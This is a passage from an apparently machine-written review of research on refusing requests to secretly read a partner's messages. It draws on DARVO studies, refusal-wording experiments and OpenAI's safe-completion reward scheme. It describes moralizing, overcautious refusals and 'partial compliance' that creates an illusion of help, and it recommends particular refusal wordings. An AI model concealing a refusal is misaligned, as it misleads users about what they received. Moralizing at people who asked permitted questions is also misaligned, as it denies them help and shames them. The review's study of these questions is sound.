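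The argument does not extend to helping with surveillance. Most of the customers wanted to protect their own devices, so staff who believed a false story would usually have done little harm to anyone else. If an assistant believes a false story and explains how to read a wife's messages, the wife is harmed. The professionals recognized a similar risk, and three groups wanted staff to verify a customer's identity in case an abuser was posing as the survivor to get into her accounts. A company can check an email address or phone number against its records, but an assistant has no such records about a user's marriage.

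The precedent also has limits. The professionals all worked in one of two US cities, the companies had already joined a coalition against stalking software, and nobody tested whether these answers helped the customers who received them.

### Abusers who say they are the victims

In 1997, the psychologist Jennifer Freyd described a pattern in which a person accused of abuse denies it, attacks the accuser's credibility and claims to be the real victim. The pattern is called DARVO, short for "deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender". *Deny, Attack, and Reverse Victim and Offender (DARVO)* (Harsey and Freyd, 2020) cites an earlier survey of 138 students who had confronted someone over a wrongdoing. Nearly 72% said the other person had used all three tactics together, and students who experienced more DARVO blamed themselves more. The survey covered wrongdoing in general and recorded only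 the accusers' side.

Harsey and Freyd tested how DARVO (deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender) affects onlookers. They gave 316 students a short description of one dating partner attacking and bruising the other, followed by each partner's account. For half the students, the attacker used DARVO, and for the rest, the attacker took responsibility and expressed remorse. Students who read the DARVO version found the victim less believable, more abusive and more responsible for the violence, even though the description had told them who attacked whom. They also judged the attacker less abusive and less responsible.

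DARVO made both the victim and the attacker less believable, so it seems to have worked mainly by creating doubt rather than by making the attacker more convincing. Male victims' credibility fell the most, from 2.49 to 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the smaller drop for female victims was not statistically significant. Some of the effect may come from comparing DARVO with a confession, since an attacker who confesses confirms the victim's story.

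In a second experiment, with 360 students and a story about sexual assault, those who first read a description of DARVO found the victim more believable and the accused man less so. This is weak support for teaching assistants to recognize the pattern, because the students had an account from each side and an assistant usually has only one. A husband who writes that his wife is violent and tells everyone that he is the abuser could be using DARVO or describing what she does to him. *How survivors get falsely accused of domestic violence* warns that even police officers, who can meet both partners, may arrest the survivor if they lack proper training.

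Bellini's study of programmes for abusive partners shows how hard it is to check one person's account. The abusive partners talked far more often about being targets of technology-facilitated abuse than about using it. One said his former partner had cloned his phone and knew where he was every day. Bellini had no way to check whether this was true. Another said he had destroyed his partner's laptop once, but in a later session admitted destroying several devices.

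The facilitators who run these programmes know far more than an assistant does. A typical course has 26 sessions, and separate support workers may tell the facilitators what the partner says. Even so, facilitators couldn't always establish what had happened, and confronting the man with something his partner had said could put her in danger.

Together, Bellini's findings and McAulay's interviews show that whether a user claims to be the victim is weak evidence of whether they are, because some abusers readily make the claim and some victims avoid it. A rule that gave more help to users who called themselves victims would therefore help those abusers and miss some victims.

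### Neither accusing the user nor taking his word

Reply 2 ("I won't help you stalk your wife. That is abusive.") is a poor response to almost everyone described in these studies. It labels a survivor an abuser, which is worse than the unwanted label of victim that the professionals warned about. A jealous man can dismiss the assistant as preachy and go to a forum where other members will encourage him.

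Even a user who really is abusive may respond badly to an accusation. The facilitators in Bellini's study stressed that they had to build trust without judging before they could challenge anyone. They feared that open distrust would make men leave the programmes, which is a known risk factor for a return to abuse. The comparison is loose because an assistant isn't running a programme that the user might leave, but an accusation would not help there either.

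In a composite example from Bellini, a man begins to explain how he used a home surveillance system to learn when his partner went out. The facilitator stops him before he can teach the method to the group, and asks everyone to think about why it matters to know where a partner is. An assistant could raise the same question, as long as it withheld the method whatever the user answered. Some facilitators avoided the whole subject for fear of giving men ideas, but one of them worried that leaving abuse unchallenged made it look acceptable, a drawback that Reply 1 shares.

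A reply can also fail by treating the user's account as proven. Suppose the husband adds that his wife hit him last week. If the assistant then explains how to read her messages on the grounds that he is a victim, anyone can get the method by telling the same story. If it withholds the method but agrees that she is an abuser, a controlling man may show her that statement or take it as another reason to think she deserves to be watched.

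His account should change the help he gets, but the assistant should still refuse to help with the monitoring. Once he has said that he is afraid, Reply 4's "If you are worried about safety" would sound as though the assistant doubted him. The reply could instead say that being hit by someone you live with is frightening, and list the domestic abuse service first. He would not have to prove his story, and if he had invented it, he would gain only the service's number.

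## How current models word their refusals

A refusal can accuse a user without describing him. For example, if an assistant tells a husband that reading his wife's messages would be wrong, it implies that he asked for something wrong. Li and colleagues drew on earlier linguistic research into how people say no to count how often models judge a request when they decline it.

### Face and blame

The sociologist Erving Goffman observed that people usually try to protect each other's image, or face, as well as their own. In 1987 Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on this idea, distinguishing positive face, the wish to be valued, from negative face, the wish to act without interference. A refusal threatens both, because the husband finds that the assistant won't side with him and loses the help he was counting on.

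A speaker can choose to some extent whose face a refusal damages. An apology or a hedge ("I'm not sure I can do that") protects the listener's face but somewhat damages the speaker's, while criticism damages the listener's positive face. Suggestions threaten the listener's negative face, because they steer him toward something he didn't ask for. Reply 4 is polite but still threatens the husband's negative face, because he asked about his wife's phone and the assistant suggests shared location, a dated record and a lawyer.

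The rationale then puts the blame on the assistant, its rules or the husband. *A closer look at explanations in refusals* (2026), a study of how 100 Chinese university students explain their refusals, also separates causes the speaker controls from those he doesn't. Someone who misses a dinner because of a fever can't help it, so nobody loses much face. An assistant rarely has an honest excuse of this kind, so it usually has to cite a rule, give a moral reason or give no reason.

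### How the coding worked

In Li and colleagues' scheme, a coder first decides, based on a reply's content, whether it carries out the request in full, in part or not at all. A reply that contains a refusal but then gives instructions for installing spyware counts as compliance. Three vague paragraphs about how phones share location count as non-compliance, because the user did not get what he asked for.

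If a reply doesn't comply, the coder records the reason it gives. If it gives several reasons, the coder records the one closest to the words of refusal. The coder treats "I can't help with that" as giving no reason, because "can't" there expresses the refusal rather than a claim about ability.

The coder then checks whether the wording makes the refusal explicit or leaves the user to infer it, and which of eleven other features it contains. These include apologies, hedges, empathy, negative stance, offers of alternatives and executed alternatives. They also include what Li and colleagues call a normative suggestion, which presents the alternative as morally better than the request ("It would be better to talk to her honestly").

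Researchers gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, four of which were reasoning modes of others in the group, and collected 3,200 replies. Of the prompts, 132 came from SORRY-Bench, a test set of unsafe requests, and 68 came from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They covered 14 categories of harm, from violent crime to defamation.

Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand and agreed on every action and every rationale. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then coded the full set. On the hand-coded sample, it matched the researchers on 95 of 100 actions and 72 of 77 rationales, but was less reliable on executed alternatives (83% agreement) and normative suggestions (81%). A second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 6 of the 20 normative suggestions the researchers had marked, so figures for that feature are rough. The overall pattern seems stable, though. When Li and colleagues repeated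 the exercise with 13 of the models and a partly new set of prompts, the rates for individual features changed by about three percentage points on average.

### Mostly moral reasons

The models complied at least partly with 21% of the prompts and refused 77%. In most of the remaining cases, a safety filter blocked the reply, so the user would have received no message from the model.

Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited inability. More than two thirds of the refusals without a reason came from three older models (GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1). GPT-4o mostly repeated one sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Without those three models, the share of refusals that gave an ethical reason rises to about 84%.

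Li and colleagues' ethical category is too broad to fully support their interpretation that models mostly blame the user's request. It covers harm, coercion, impropriety and illegality, so it includes both "I can't help with content that humiliates someone" and Reply 2 ("I won't help you stalk your wife. That is abusive."). Negative stance is a better measure of accusation because it counts only replies that call the request or the intention behind it wrong, illegal or harmful. Excluding the three older models, it appeared in 55% to 91% of refusals. But it also counts judgments of the act, so it doesn't separate "that is illegal" from "you are being abusive".

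Four of the models differ in ways that matter for monitoring requests:

| Share of refusals with… | GPT-4o | GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an ethical reason | 8% | 87% | 92% | 75% |
| negative stance | 4% | 61% | 82% | 91% |
| empathy | 7% | 7% | 21% | 35% |
| an offer of an alternative | 4% | 85% | 71% | 13% |
| an executed alternative | 7% | 39% | 44% | 67% |

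Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most judgmental of the 16 models, but it also most often gave substantive help with a safer alternative. A frightened spouse would have been more likely to get useful help from it than from GPT-4o, but also much more likely to be scolded. The comparison is uneven because Gemini refused only 55% of the prompts, while the other three refused at least 78%, so its refusals may concern worse requests.

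A model can decline a request without the moral tone. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that shifting a model's internal activity in different directions produced refusals each time, but with systematically different framings.

Across all the models, 55% of refusals offered an alternative and 39% carried one out, so the more common form gives a frightened person nothing to act on. The coding records only whether an alternative is present, so a list of tips that could endanger an abused wife would count the same as a good referral.

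Li and colleagues also criticise the refusals for being blunt. Nine in ten were explicit, almost none began with an explanation, and the AI judge found no hedges. For monitoring requests, bluntness is mostly an advantage. A hedged refusal might lead the husband to think a second attempt could work, and it might keep a frightened user waiting for help that isn't coming.

OpenAI announced in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the new model would tone down "overly defensive or moralizing preambles". Li and colleagues nevertheless found negative stance in 61% of GPT-5.3's refusals, against 55% for the earlier GPT-5. Both claims can be true, because OpenAI was comparing the model with GPT-5.2, which Li and colleagues did not test, and was mainly describing preambles to answers rather than refusals.

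### Fewer apologies

Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbot refusals tended to open apologetically and then moralize, advising users about what was "important" and "not appropriate". Newer models have largely dropped the apologetic opening but still moralize.

Li and colleagues followed OpenAI and Anthropic models over time and found that apologies in refusals fell steeply. The two companies' models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, both from 2025, did so in 40%, and by early 2026 the rate was between 0 and 4%. Other developers' models don't show the same trend. The two Llama models never apologized, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B apologized in 61% of its refusals.

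Li and colleagues ask whether the decline was deliberate or a side effect of training for something else. At Anthropic it was at least partly deliberate. PromptHub (2024) reproduces a system prompt that told Claude to refuse without apologizing and to avoid opening with "I'm sorry". The prompt can't explain the figures, because Li and colleagues reached the models through a programming interface, and Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that such instructions apply to its apps and not to that interface. But it shows what Anthropic wanted in the summer of 2024, and later training may have had the same aim. Willison quotes a more recent prompt, for Claude Fable 5.1, that discourages excessive apology, though only toward rude users.

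For the same reason, the figures may not match what users of the Claude app would have seen. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the app's system prompt included an instruction to decline as briefly as possible, without offering alternatives, when someone seemed to have questionable intentions. If Claude had judged the frightened husband's intentions questionable, he would have received something close to Reply 1.

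The loss of apologies is not obviously a bad thing. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz give reasons to think that a chatbot can't apologize, since it can't feel remorse or take responsibility. "I'm sorry, but I can't help you read her messages" also implies that the husband could fairly have expected secret access to them. Sympathy for his situation doesn't imply this, but Li and colleagues found no sustained rise in sympathy or other friendly features to make up for the missing apologies.

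### Concern that accuses

Some of the sympathy that models express isn't kind. Li and colleagues found empathy in 23% of replies to requests about sexual crimes, compared with 8% for hate speech, but when they read the replies, some of the concern treated the user as ill or dangerous. For example, when asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and urged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. This counts as empathy under the coding scheme, though the user may well take it as a diagnosis.

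That reply suits a request about stabbing better than it would suit the husband's. The equivalent for him would be "If you are struggling with jealousy or controlling behaviour, a counsellor can help." It sounds gentle, but a man who is afraid of his wife would conclude that the assistant thinks he is the abuser. Reply 4 uses the same construction ("If you are worried about safety or custody"), but it implies that he may be in danger rather than dangerous to someone else.

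Models also make the opposite mistake and moralize. Replies about suicide and self-harm were the most caring in the sample, yet about 40% of those refusals took a negative stance toward the request. Li and colleagues point out that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude because people who are suicidal or self-harming often already feel ashamed. Many abuse survivors also feel ashamed. If models moralize this often to users who say they are in distress, there is little reason to expect them to be gentler with a survivor who mentions a phone but not the abuse.

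Li and colleagues coded texts and did not ask readers how they felt. They measured the accusation that politeness theory predicts people will hear, and experiments are needed to test whether users do hear it.

Their data also include little about monitoring in particular. The privacy category contains only ten prompts, and it covers private information in general, not just spying on partners. Refusal rates there ran from 60% for Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode to 100% for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but one changed answer would move a model's rate by ten points. Li and colleagues report no separate figures for how the models worded those refusals.

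### Coding the four sample replies

Reply 1 ("I can't help with that") is GPT-4o's stock answer without the apology. Reply 2 gives an ethical rationale and takes a negative stance, as the newer models typically do, but it leaves out the alternative they would typically mention.

Reply 3 ("I can only help if she has agreed") is hard to code under the scheme. Its rationale could be coded as ethical, because it depends on her agreement, or as absent, because the reply doesn't include a reason why monitoring her without that agreement would be wrong. The scheme also has no code for a condition that the user could claim to have met. It therefore can't detect refusals that coach users on what to claim, and a model that ended every refusal with such a condition might look unusually polite.

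Reply 4 is explicit and contains executed alternatives. It is close to the codebook's example of that feature, a reply that declines to help someone hack an account and explains how to secure one's own. The mention of a domestic abuse service probably also counts as empathy. The rationale, "because she would have no say in it", is ethical, so Reply 4 falls into the same 70% as Reply 2. Unlike Reply 2, it is not coded for negative stance, because it never calls the request wrong and, under the coding rules, coders leave out any feature they are unsure about.

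The scheme also has no code for refusals that mention the interests of the person who would be watched. It codes both "that is illegal" and "she would have no say in it" as ethical. The study can show that models usually give moral reasons, but not how often those reasons mention that person.

### How to name the absent person's interests

The grammar of a sentence about the wife partly determines whether it reads as an accusation against her husband. "You would be violating her privacy" makes him the subject of a verb that implies wrongdoing. "She would have no say in it" makes her the subject and describes no wrongdoing. "Everyone deserves privacy" mentions neither of them, so he can agree with it and carry on.

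It also matters that the facts in the sentence come from the husband's own request. He wrote that he wanted to see the messages "without her knowing". "In secret" repeats this, and "she would have no say in it" follows from it, since she can't object to something she doesn't know about. He may dislike the reason, but he can't say that the assistant made it up, as he could with "stalk".

Reply 4 still implies some blame. If the assistant declines because the wife would lose something, the husband can easily infer that the loss would be his fault, since he made the request. But the psychologist Bernard Weiner, whose work Li and colleagues draw on, argued that people judge responsibility by whether someone could have acted otherwise and whether he had an excuse. Reply 4 leaves both questions open. The husband may not have thought about her side of it, or he may have felt that he had no other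 way to protect himself. An accusation of stalking settles both questions, because stalking is deliberate.

A harder objection is that any mention of her interests wounds a husband whom she beats. One way to test a wording is to suppose that she is violent and read it again:

| Wording | If the wife is violent |
|---|---|
| "She deserves to feel safe with you." | Makes him the danger and her the victim |
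| "That would betray her trust." | Assumes a trust that may not exist |
| "That would violate her privacy." | Still true, but charges him with a wrong |
| "She would have no say in it." | Still true, and silent about her character |
| "I wouldn't help her read yours, either." | Protects him as well |

The objection is sound against wordings that describe the wife or the marriage, which include much of what an assistant might say about her. It does not apply to wordings that mention her only to make a point about secrecy or consent, because that point would hold for any two adults.

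Only the last wording shows an abused husband, whose wife may well go through his phone, that the rule does not favor her. However, an assistant should say it only if it is true, and models are known to refuse less often when the target is a partner. It is also a weak reason, because a jealous husband with nothing to hide might answer that his wife is welcome to go through his phone.

When a husband asks to read his wife's messages, an assistant could mention the people who write to her. Her messages contain her sister's troubles and her friends' confidences, which deserve protection no matter how she treats her husband. The same reason applies to a teenager's friends and an employee's colleagues. It fails when the husband suspects an affair, because one of the people writing to her is then the person he most resents. It also doesn't apply to requests to track her location.

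Even a neutrally worded refusal may hurt a battered husband, so the assistant should keep it short and move quickly to help meant for him. If he has said that his wife hits him, the assistant can leave her out of the refusal and decline only the secrecy ("I won't help with reading anyone's messages in secret"), because his safety is then more urgent.

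## Experiments on how people react to different refusals

Politeness theory predicts that a moral reason will sound like blame and that a bare "no" will seem cold. Researchers have tested similar predictions by showing people differently worded refusals and asking for their reactions. No known experiment has tested refusals of requests to spy on a partner or employee, or recruited abuse survivors to judge them. In the larger experiments, participants rated replies to questions the researchers had chosen, so the results are better evidence of how a refusal sounds than of what a jealous or frightened person would do after reading it.

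*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, compared four styles of denial in two studies, one on requests beyond a model's technical abilities and the other on requests that its policies restrict. The baseline denial was brief and gave no reason. The other three styles were factual, opinionated and diverting, with the diverting style steering the user toward something else. Participants found the baseline the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally liked the diverting style. Reply 1 ("I can't help with that") is a baseline denial, while Reply 4 diverts the husband toward open location sharing and other help.

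### Five ways of answering the same question

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that also varied the user's motive. In it, 480 people in the United States rated 3,840 replies in total.

Each participant used four mock chatbots, which covered offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot two neutrally worded questions, one after reading a harmless motive and the other after reading a malicious one. One question asked for the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone. The harmless motive was to help a relative recover family photos and messages, and the malicious one was to expose someone else's private conversations. This was the closest of the 20 questions to a monitoring request, but it did not include the husband's phrase "without her knowing", so the chatbot had no sign of secrecy.

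For half the participants, the chatbots answered the harmless requests fully and refused the malicious ones. For the other half, they did the reverse. Everyone therefore saw four full answers and one refusal of each type, all written in advance by GPT-4o. After each reply, participants rated it on several seven-point scales. The average scores below follow from the regression estimates that Zheng and colleagues report:

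| Strategy | Example | Helpful | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | A complete, specific answer | 5.4 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | General remarks on the topic, with no sign of refusal | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Redirection | "I can't provide specifics", then an offer of general resources | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Explained refusal | "I cannot assist with that because…" | 2.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
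| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Adding a reason to a refusal improved every rating, especially transparency. Redirection was rated slightly higher than an explained refusal on helpfulness but lower on transparency and appropriateness. Explaining and redirecting seem to meet different needs, which is some support for combining them, as Reply 4 does.

The way the chatbot worded its reply explained about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the user's motive explained 0.04%. Participants apparently judged what the chatbot should have done largely by what it did. They also preferred full answers to refusals, even when playing someone with a malicious purpose.

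Motive did affect how much people minded a refusal. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered satisfaction by about 0.8 points when the motive was harmless and by about 2 points when it was malicious. It was still the best-liked refusal in both cases, and direct refusal was the least liked. This is somewhat reassuring when an assistant can't tell a frightened husband from a controlling one, because both kinds of user preferred the same refusal wording. But the participants were only acting out their motives, with much less at stake than a man who really believes his wife is cheating, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they stayed in role.

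Models' refusals at the time did not match these preferences. Across nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partial compliance was less common than the other types of refusal. The GPT-4 models used direct refusals the most, while Claude tended to redirect. Zheng and colleagues also tested six reward models, which score replies and can guide a model's training. These often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious.

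### Refusals that people may not notice

Partial compliance probably did well because participants got something relevant to read and were never told no. When participants rated how far the chatbot had complied, partial compliance scored only 1.3 points below a full answer, while direct refusal scored 4.2 points below. Many participants seem to have taken a deliberately vague answer for a real attempt to help. Zheng and colleagues describe the strategy as creating "an illusion of compliance".

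The main objection to partial compliance is that it seems more transparent than it is. Participants rated it the most transparent type of refusal, slightly ahead of refusals that openly gave a reason. They hadn't seen what the chatbot left out, so they had little reason to mark it down for hiding something. Ratings collected straight after a reply will tend to favour concealment as long as users don't notice it.

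Some people come to notice and resent soft refusals, which redirect the conversation without openly declining. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed a woman who used chatbots for emotional support. She said that soft refusals can feel gentler to newcomers, but she had come to see them as "camouflaged" and preferred hard refusals because she could at least tell when they were happening.

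Models may be moving toward camouflaged refusals on some subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia text and found that newer ones such as GPT-5 increasingly gave replies that implied some compliance but didn't do what the user had asked. But most of the refusals of harmful requests that Li and colleagues coded were explicit, so the trend may not extend to monitoring requests.

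Anthropic's constitution rules out partial compliance because it is dishonest, and the experiment is not a good reason to overrule the constitution. Many of the questions Zheng and colleagues used, such as how vaccines work or what a balanced diet does, have useful and safe general answers. A general answer about reading a wife's messages would be less useful to a frightened husband and less safe for her. Reply 4 may keep some of the benefit of partial compliance without the concealment, because it declines openly and then gives him something to act on. The closest strategy in the experiment, redirection, scored much lower than partial compliance, but its model example only offers general resources. Whether actually providing an alternative would score higher is untested.

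### When a reason helps

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations still help when refusals become frequent. Their 599 American participants each rated replies to 18 factual questions. Some received no refusals, while others received two or four. Refusals either gave no explanation or included a reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information.

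When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When there were four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. If the same is true of monitoring requests, a frightened spouse who has reworded the question several times will get little comfort from another explanation, and the assistant would do better to add practical help. But the reasons in this experiment concerned missing or conflicting information, not the user's conduct or anyone else's interests.

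Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. User satisfaction alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a refusal, because the husband would probably be most satisfied with the spying instructions he asked for.

People may accept a reason more readily if it fits what they already believe. Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, had a chatbot refuse 22 creative writers' ordinary requests, such as to draft a story outline. In each refusal, the chatbot said that an AI lacks human experience, argued that relying on one was bad for the writer, and suggested three other activities. The writers generally wanted both an explanation and alternatives. They were more willing to reconsider their use of AI when a refusal matched their own views about good writing, such as the value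 of originality or of doing the work themselves.

The writers disagreed about the moral argument. One who wanted the AI to be a tool heard it as "scolding", while another who wanted a collaborator found it "caring". Several objected to a deliberately critical version that called them lazy, though a few said such a challenge would motivate them. Qin and colleagues did not measure how common each reaction was. The reactions may also differ for monitoring requests, because someone refused help with a story has much less to be ashamed of than someone accused of stalking.

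For monitoring requests, this suggests giving reasons that relate to the user's goal. A parent preparing for a custody hearing might listen to a warning that secretly obtained messages could cause trouble in court, and a manager might care about the company's legal position. But such reasons protect the absent person only while the user's interests coincide with theirs. If a lawyer told the parent that the messages would be admissible, the objection would disappear. The objection that a wife has no say in being monitored would still apply, but a husband who thinks marriage entitles him to her messages may not accept it.

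### Blame and harm to someone else

People seem to dislike refusals on ethical grounds more than refusals on technical grounds. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between replies from two models. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16%, and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals were less unpopular when the request was clearly sensitive, and refusals did better when they were detailed and relevant to the request.

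These figures come from real users asking their own questions, unlike those from most of the experiments. But the refusals were not randomly assigned. Requests that draw a moral objection probably differ from those a model can't carry out, so the moral wording may not explain the whole gap.

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) randomly assigned a chatbot's wording in *Polite But Boring?*, but the chatbot corrected people instead of refusing their requests. Each of the 158 participants told it about a plan that went against good advice, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. The blunt version began with "You should not", while the polite version asked whether they had considered something else. On seven-point scales, bluntness raised anger from 1.73 to 2.45 and the sense that their freedom was threatened from 2.00 to 2.75. It was also less persuasive. Participants weren't very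 angry in either case, but the chatbot had criticized them for nothing worse than a bad diet or a wasteful habit.

In a third version, the chatbot let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself, which caused almost as much anger as bluntness did (2.39). Similarly, an assistant that wrote "I'm sure you mean well, but people who ask this are often controlling" might gain little from the kind opening, because the husband would still learn what it suspected.

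Cox and colleagues also compared plans that affected the participant with plans that affected society, such as flying instead of taking the train. Blunt corrections caused somewhat more anger when the plan affected society (2.63 against 2.26), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Polite corrections caused similarly little anger in both cases. This is the nearest available evidence on naming the absent person in a refusal. It is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people can hear about others' interests without taking offence if the wording is gentle. However, "society" is much less personal than a wife whom the husband may resent or fear.

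Trials of online warnings provide different evidence because they record what people do. The Australian criminologist Jeremy Prichard and colleagues set up a decoy pornography website and showed randomly chosen visitors a warning before they entered. Some warnings were about harm, and others were about the risk of being traced or breaking the law. The second kind seems to have turned more visitors away.

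Mentioning the law might therefore deter more husbands than mentioning their wives, but the result may not carry over well. The visitors were looking for images of strangers, whereas the husband knows the person who would be harmed, and he may think that nobody could catch him using a phone in his own home. Still, the trials are a reason not to assume that mentioning the absent person is the most effective deterrent. Part of the reason to mention the wife is fairness to her, which applies whether or not it changes his mind.

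### Refusals of people in distress

Some people who send monitoring requests are frightened or ashamed, and we can learn little about them from experiments with paid volunteers. A study by Tang and colleagues is more relevant. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. They didn't randomly assign different refusals, so their findings can suggest why a wording hurts but not how much.

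The users read refusals as signs of whether they had done something wrong, rather than literally. The woman who preferred hard refusals for their clarity had still felt ashamed the first time she received one. She liked how Replika, a companion chatbot, said it was still learning how to talk about the topic. Blaming the system's limits spares the user shame, but it would usually be untrue for a monitoring request.

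An assistant could mention a real limit, such as "I can't tell from here what is happening between you." That would blame no one and would explain why the reply covers several possibilities. But it would be a poor reason for refusing, because it invites the husband to supply the missing facts and expect a different answer.

The professionals wanted refusals to acknowledge the user's feelings before pointing to other help. They mostly supported referring people to human services, but one said that giving only a crisis number could feel as though the AI was "hanging up on them". A user who had been told to see a doctor felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could. Reply 4 may avoid some of these reactions by explaining that the service or lawyer can advise on how to use the record and the messages.

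One user responded to refusals by switching to another company's chatbot. A husband who wants to monitor his wife could do the same, so a refusal that makes him feel ashamed may leave his wife somewhat less protected as well as hurting him. None of the experiments followed participants long enough to show whether better wording makes people less likely to look elsewhere.

### Ranking the four replies

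The person who asked would probably react best to Reply 4. The experiments support giving a reason and suggesting an alternative, and the interviews support saying no openly. No experiment has tested a reason like the one about the wife ("because she would have no say in it"), so it is an inference that including it doesn't cancel these advantages.

Reply 3 ("I can only help if she has agreed") probably ranks second, but this is almost entirely inference, because nobody has tested a refusal that states a condition. The reply seems to leave a full answer possible, and participants preferred full answers to every kind of refusal.

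Reply 1 comes third, and the evidence against it is the most direct. Wester et al. and Zheng et al. both found that people liked a bare denial least of the refusals tested. Nahar et al. found that people were less satisfied with a bare denial than with an explained refusal, at least when refusals were infrequent.

Ranking Reply 2 ("I won't help you stalk your wife. That is abusive.") last is again an inference, and one result is evidence against it. Zheng and colleagues found that explained refusals did better than bare ones, and Reply 2 does give a reason. But the reason in their example was the harm that the information might enable, and it did not describe the user as an abuser. The anger at blunt corrections and the shame that Tang and colleagues recorded suggest that an accusation would lose more goodwill than the reason gains.

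The wife would rank the replies differently. Reply 3 might please her husband more than Reply 1, but only because it lets him think he can still get what he asked for.

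## Training experiments on refusal wording

Reward models like those Zheng and colleagues tested help shape how an assistant talks. Developers usually teach a model to decline requests in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies to example requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Reinforcement learning does little to remove a fault that doesn't lower the score, so an assistant could keep calling frightened husbands stalkers unless its developer makes sure the score penalizes that.

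### The examples in safe-completion training

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025, and it uses both steps. For the supervised step, Yuan and colleagues gave a reasoning model safety-related requests, each with OpenAI's written policy for its category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and an instruction to consult that policy. The model wrote out its reasoning and a reply, and another model, which could also see the policy, filtered out unsafe replies. The researchers then trained the new model on the requests, reasoning and replies but left out the policy text, so the new model had to learn to apply the policy without seeing it.

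OpenAI had used much the same procedure for its o1 and o3 models, but had instructed them to decide whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training replaces that choice with the three modes described earlier, which range from a direct answer to a refusal with redirection.

The tone of the training examples matters because the model imitates it. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a user asks about paying for gum and walking out of a shop with earbuds in a bag. The reply is a refusal that mentions "the obvious ethical issues", warns of legal consequences for anyone who is caught, and suggests saving up for the earbuds. It is polite but moralizes a little, and the user could hardly have overlooked the alternative it suggests. It also gives no reason that concerns the shop, the absent party. An equivalent reply to the husband would mention the obvious ethical issues with reading his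 wife's messages, warn him about the law, and suggest that he ask her. This is only one example, and the rest of the training data may have been different.

### How the reward works

In the reinforcement-learning step, each reply gets a safety score, *s*, and a helpfulness score, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward, *r*, is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply that fully follows the policy has a safety score of 1, and a severe or definite violation scores 0. Borderline violations of low severity fall in between. The helpfulness score covers both direct help, which does what the user asked, and indirect help, which supports the user's "underlying well-being and goals" by offering clear and relevant alternatives or by refusing in a transparent and well-reasoned way.

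The safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, so a reply must do well on both to earn a high reward. Clear, accurate instructions for spying on a wife would earn nothing if they scored 0 for safety, but would still earn something if the scores were added. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but earns little because it is unhelpful. When a full answer would break the policy, the model can earn a high reward only by helping indirectly.

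The safety score depends on what the policy counts as a violation, and OpenAI changed its policy on illicit wrongdoing for this method. The old policy was based on whether the user seemed to want advice for wrongdoing, while the new one is based on whether the reply would give "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and help with ideas can all count. The model may answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. But if the user clearly states an intent to harm, the model should decline courteously and leave out even the general information, much as the Model Spec's "Safe Complete" instruction makes an exception for openly illicit requests.

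### Comparisons with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3. This second comparison is more realistic but less controlled, because GPT-5 is also more capable in other respects.

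The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. A reasoning model labelled every prompt as benign, dual-use (unclear in purpose) or malicious, then graded each reply as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. One of the paper's dual-use examples is asking how to regain access to an account, because the answer could help someone break into another person's account. The husband's question might well count as malicious, because he says that his wife must not know and the labelling tended towards the more suspicious category.

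| Effect of safe-completion training | Controlled pair | GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, benign prompts | About the same | Higher |
| Safety, dual-use prompts | Higher | 9 percentage points higher |
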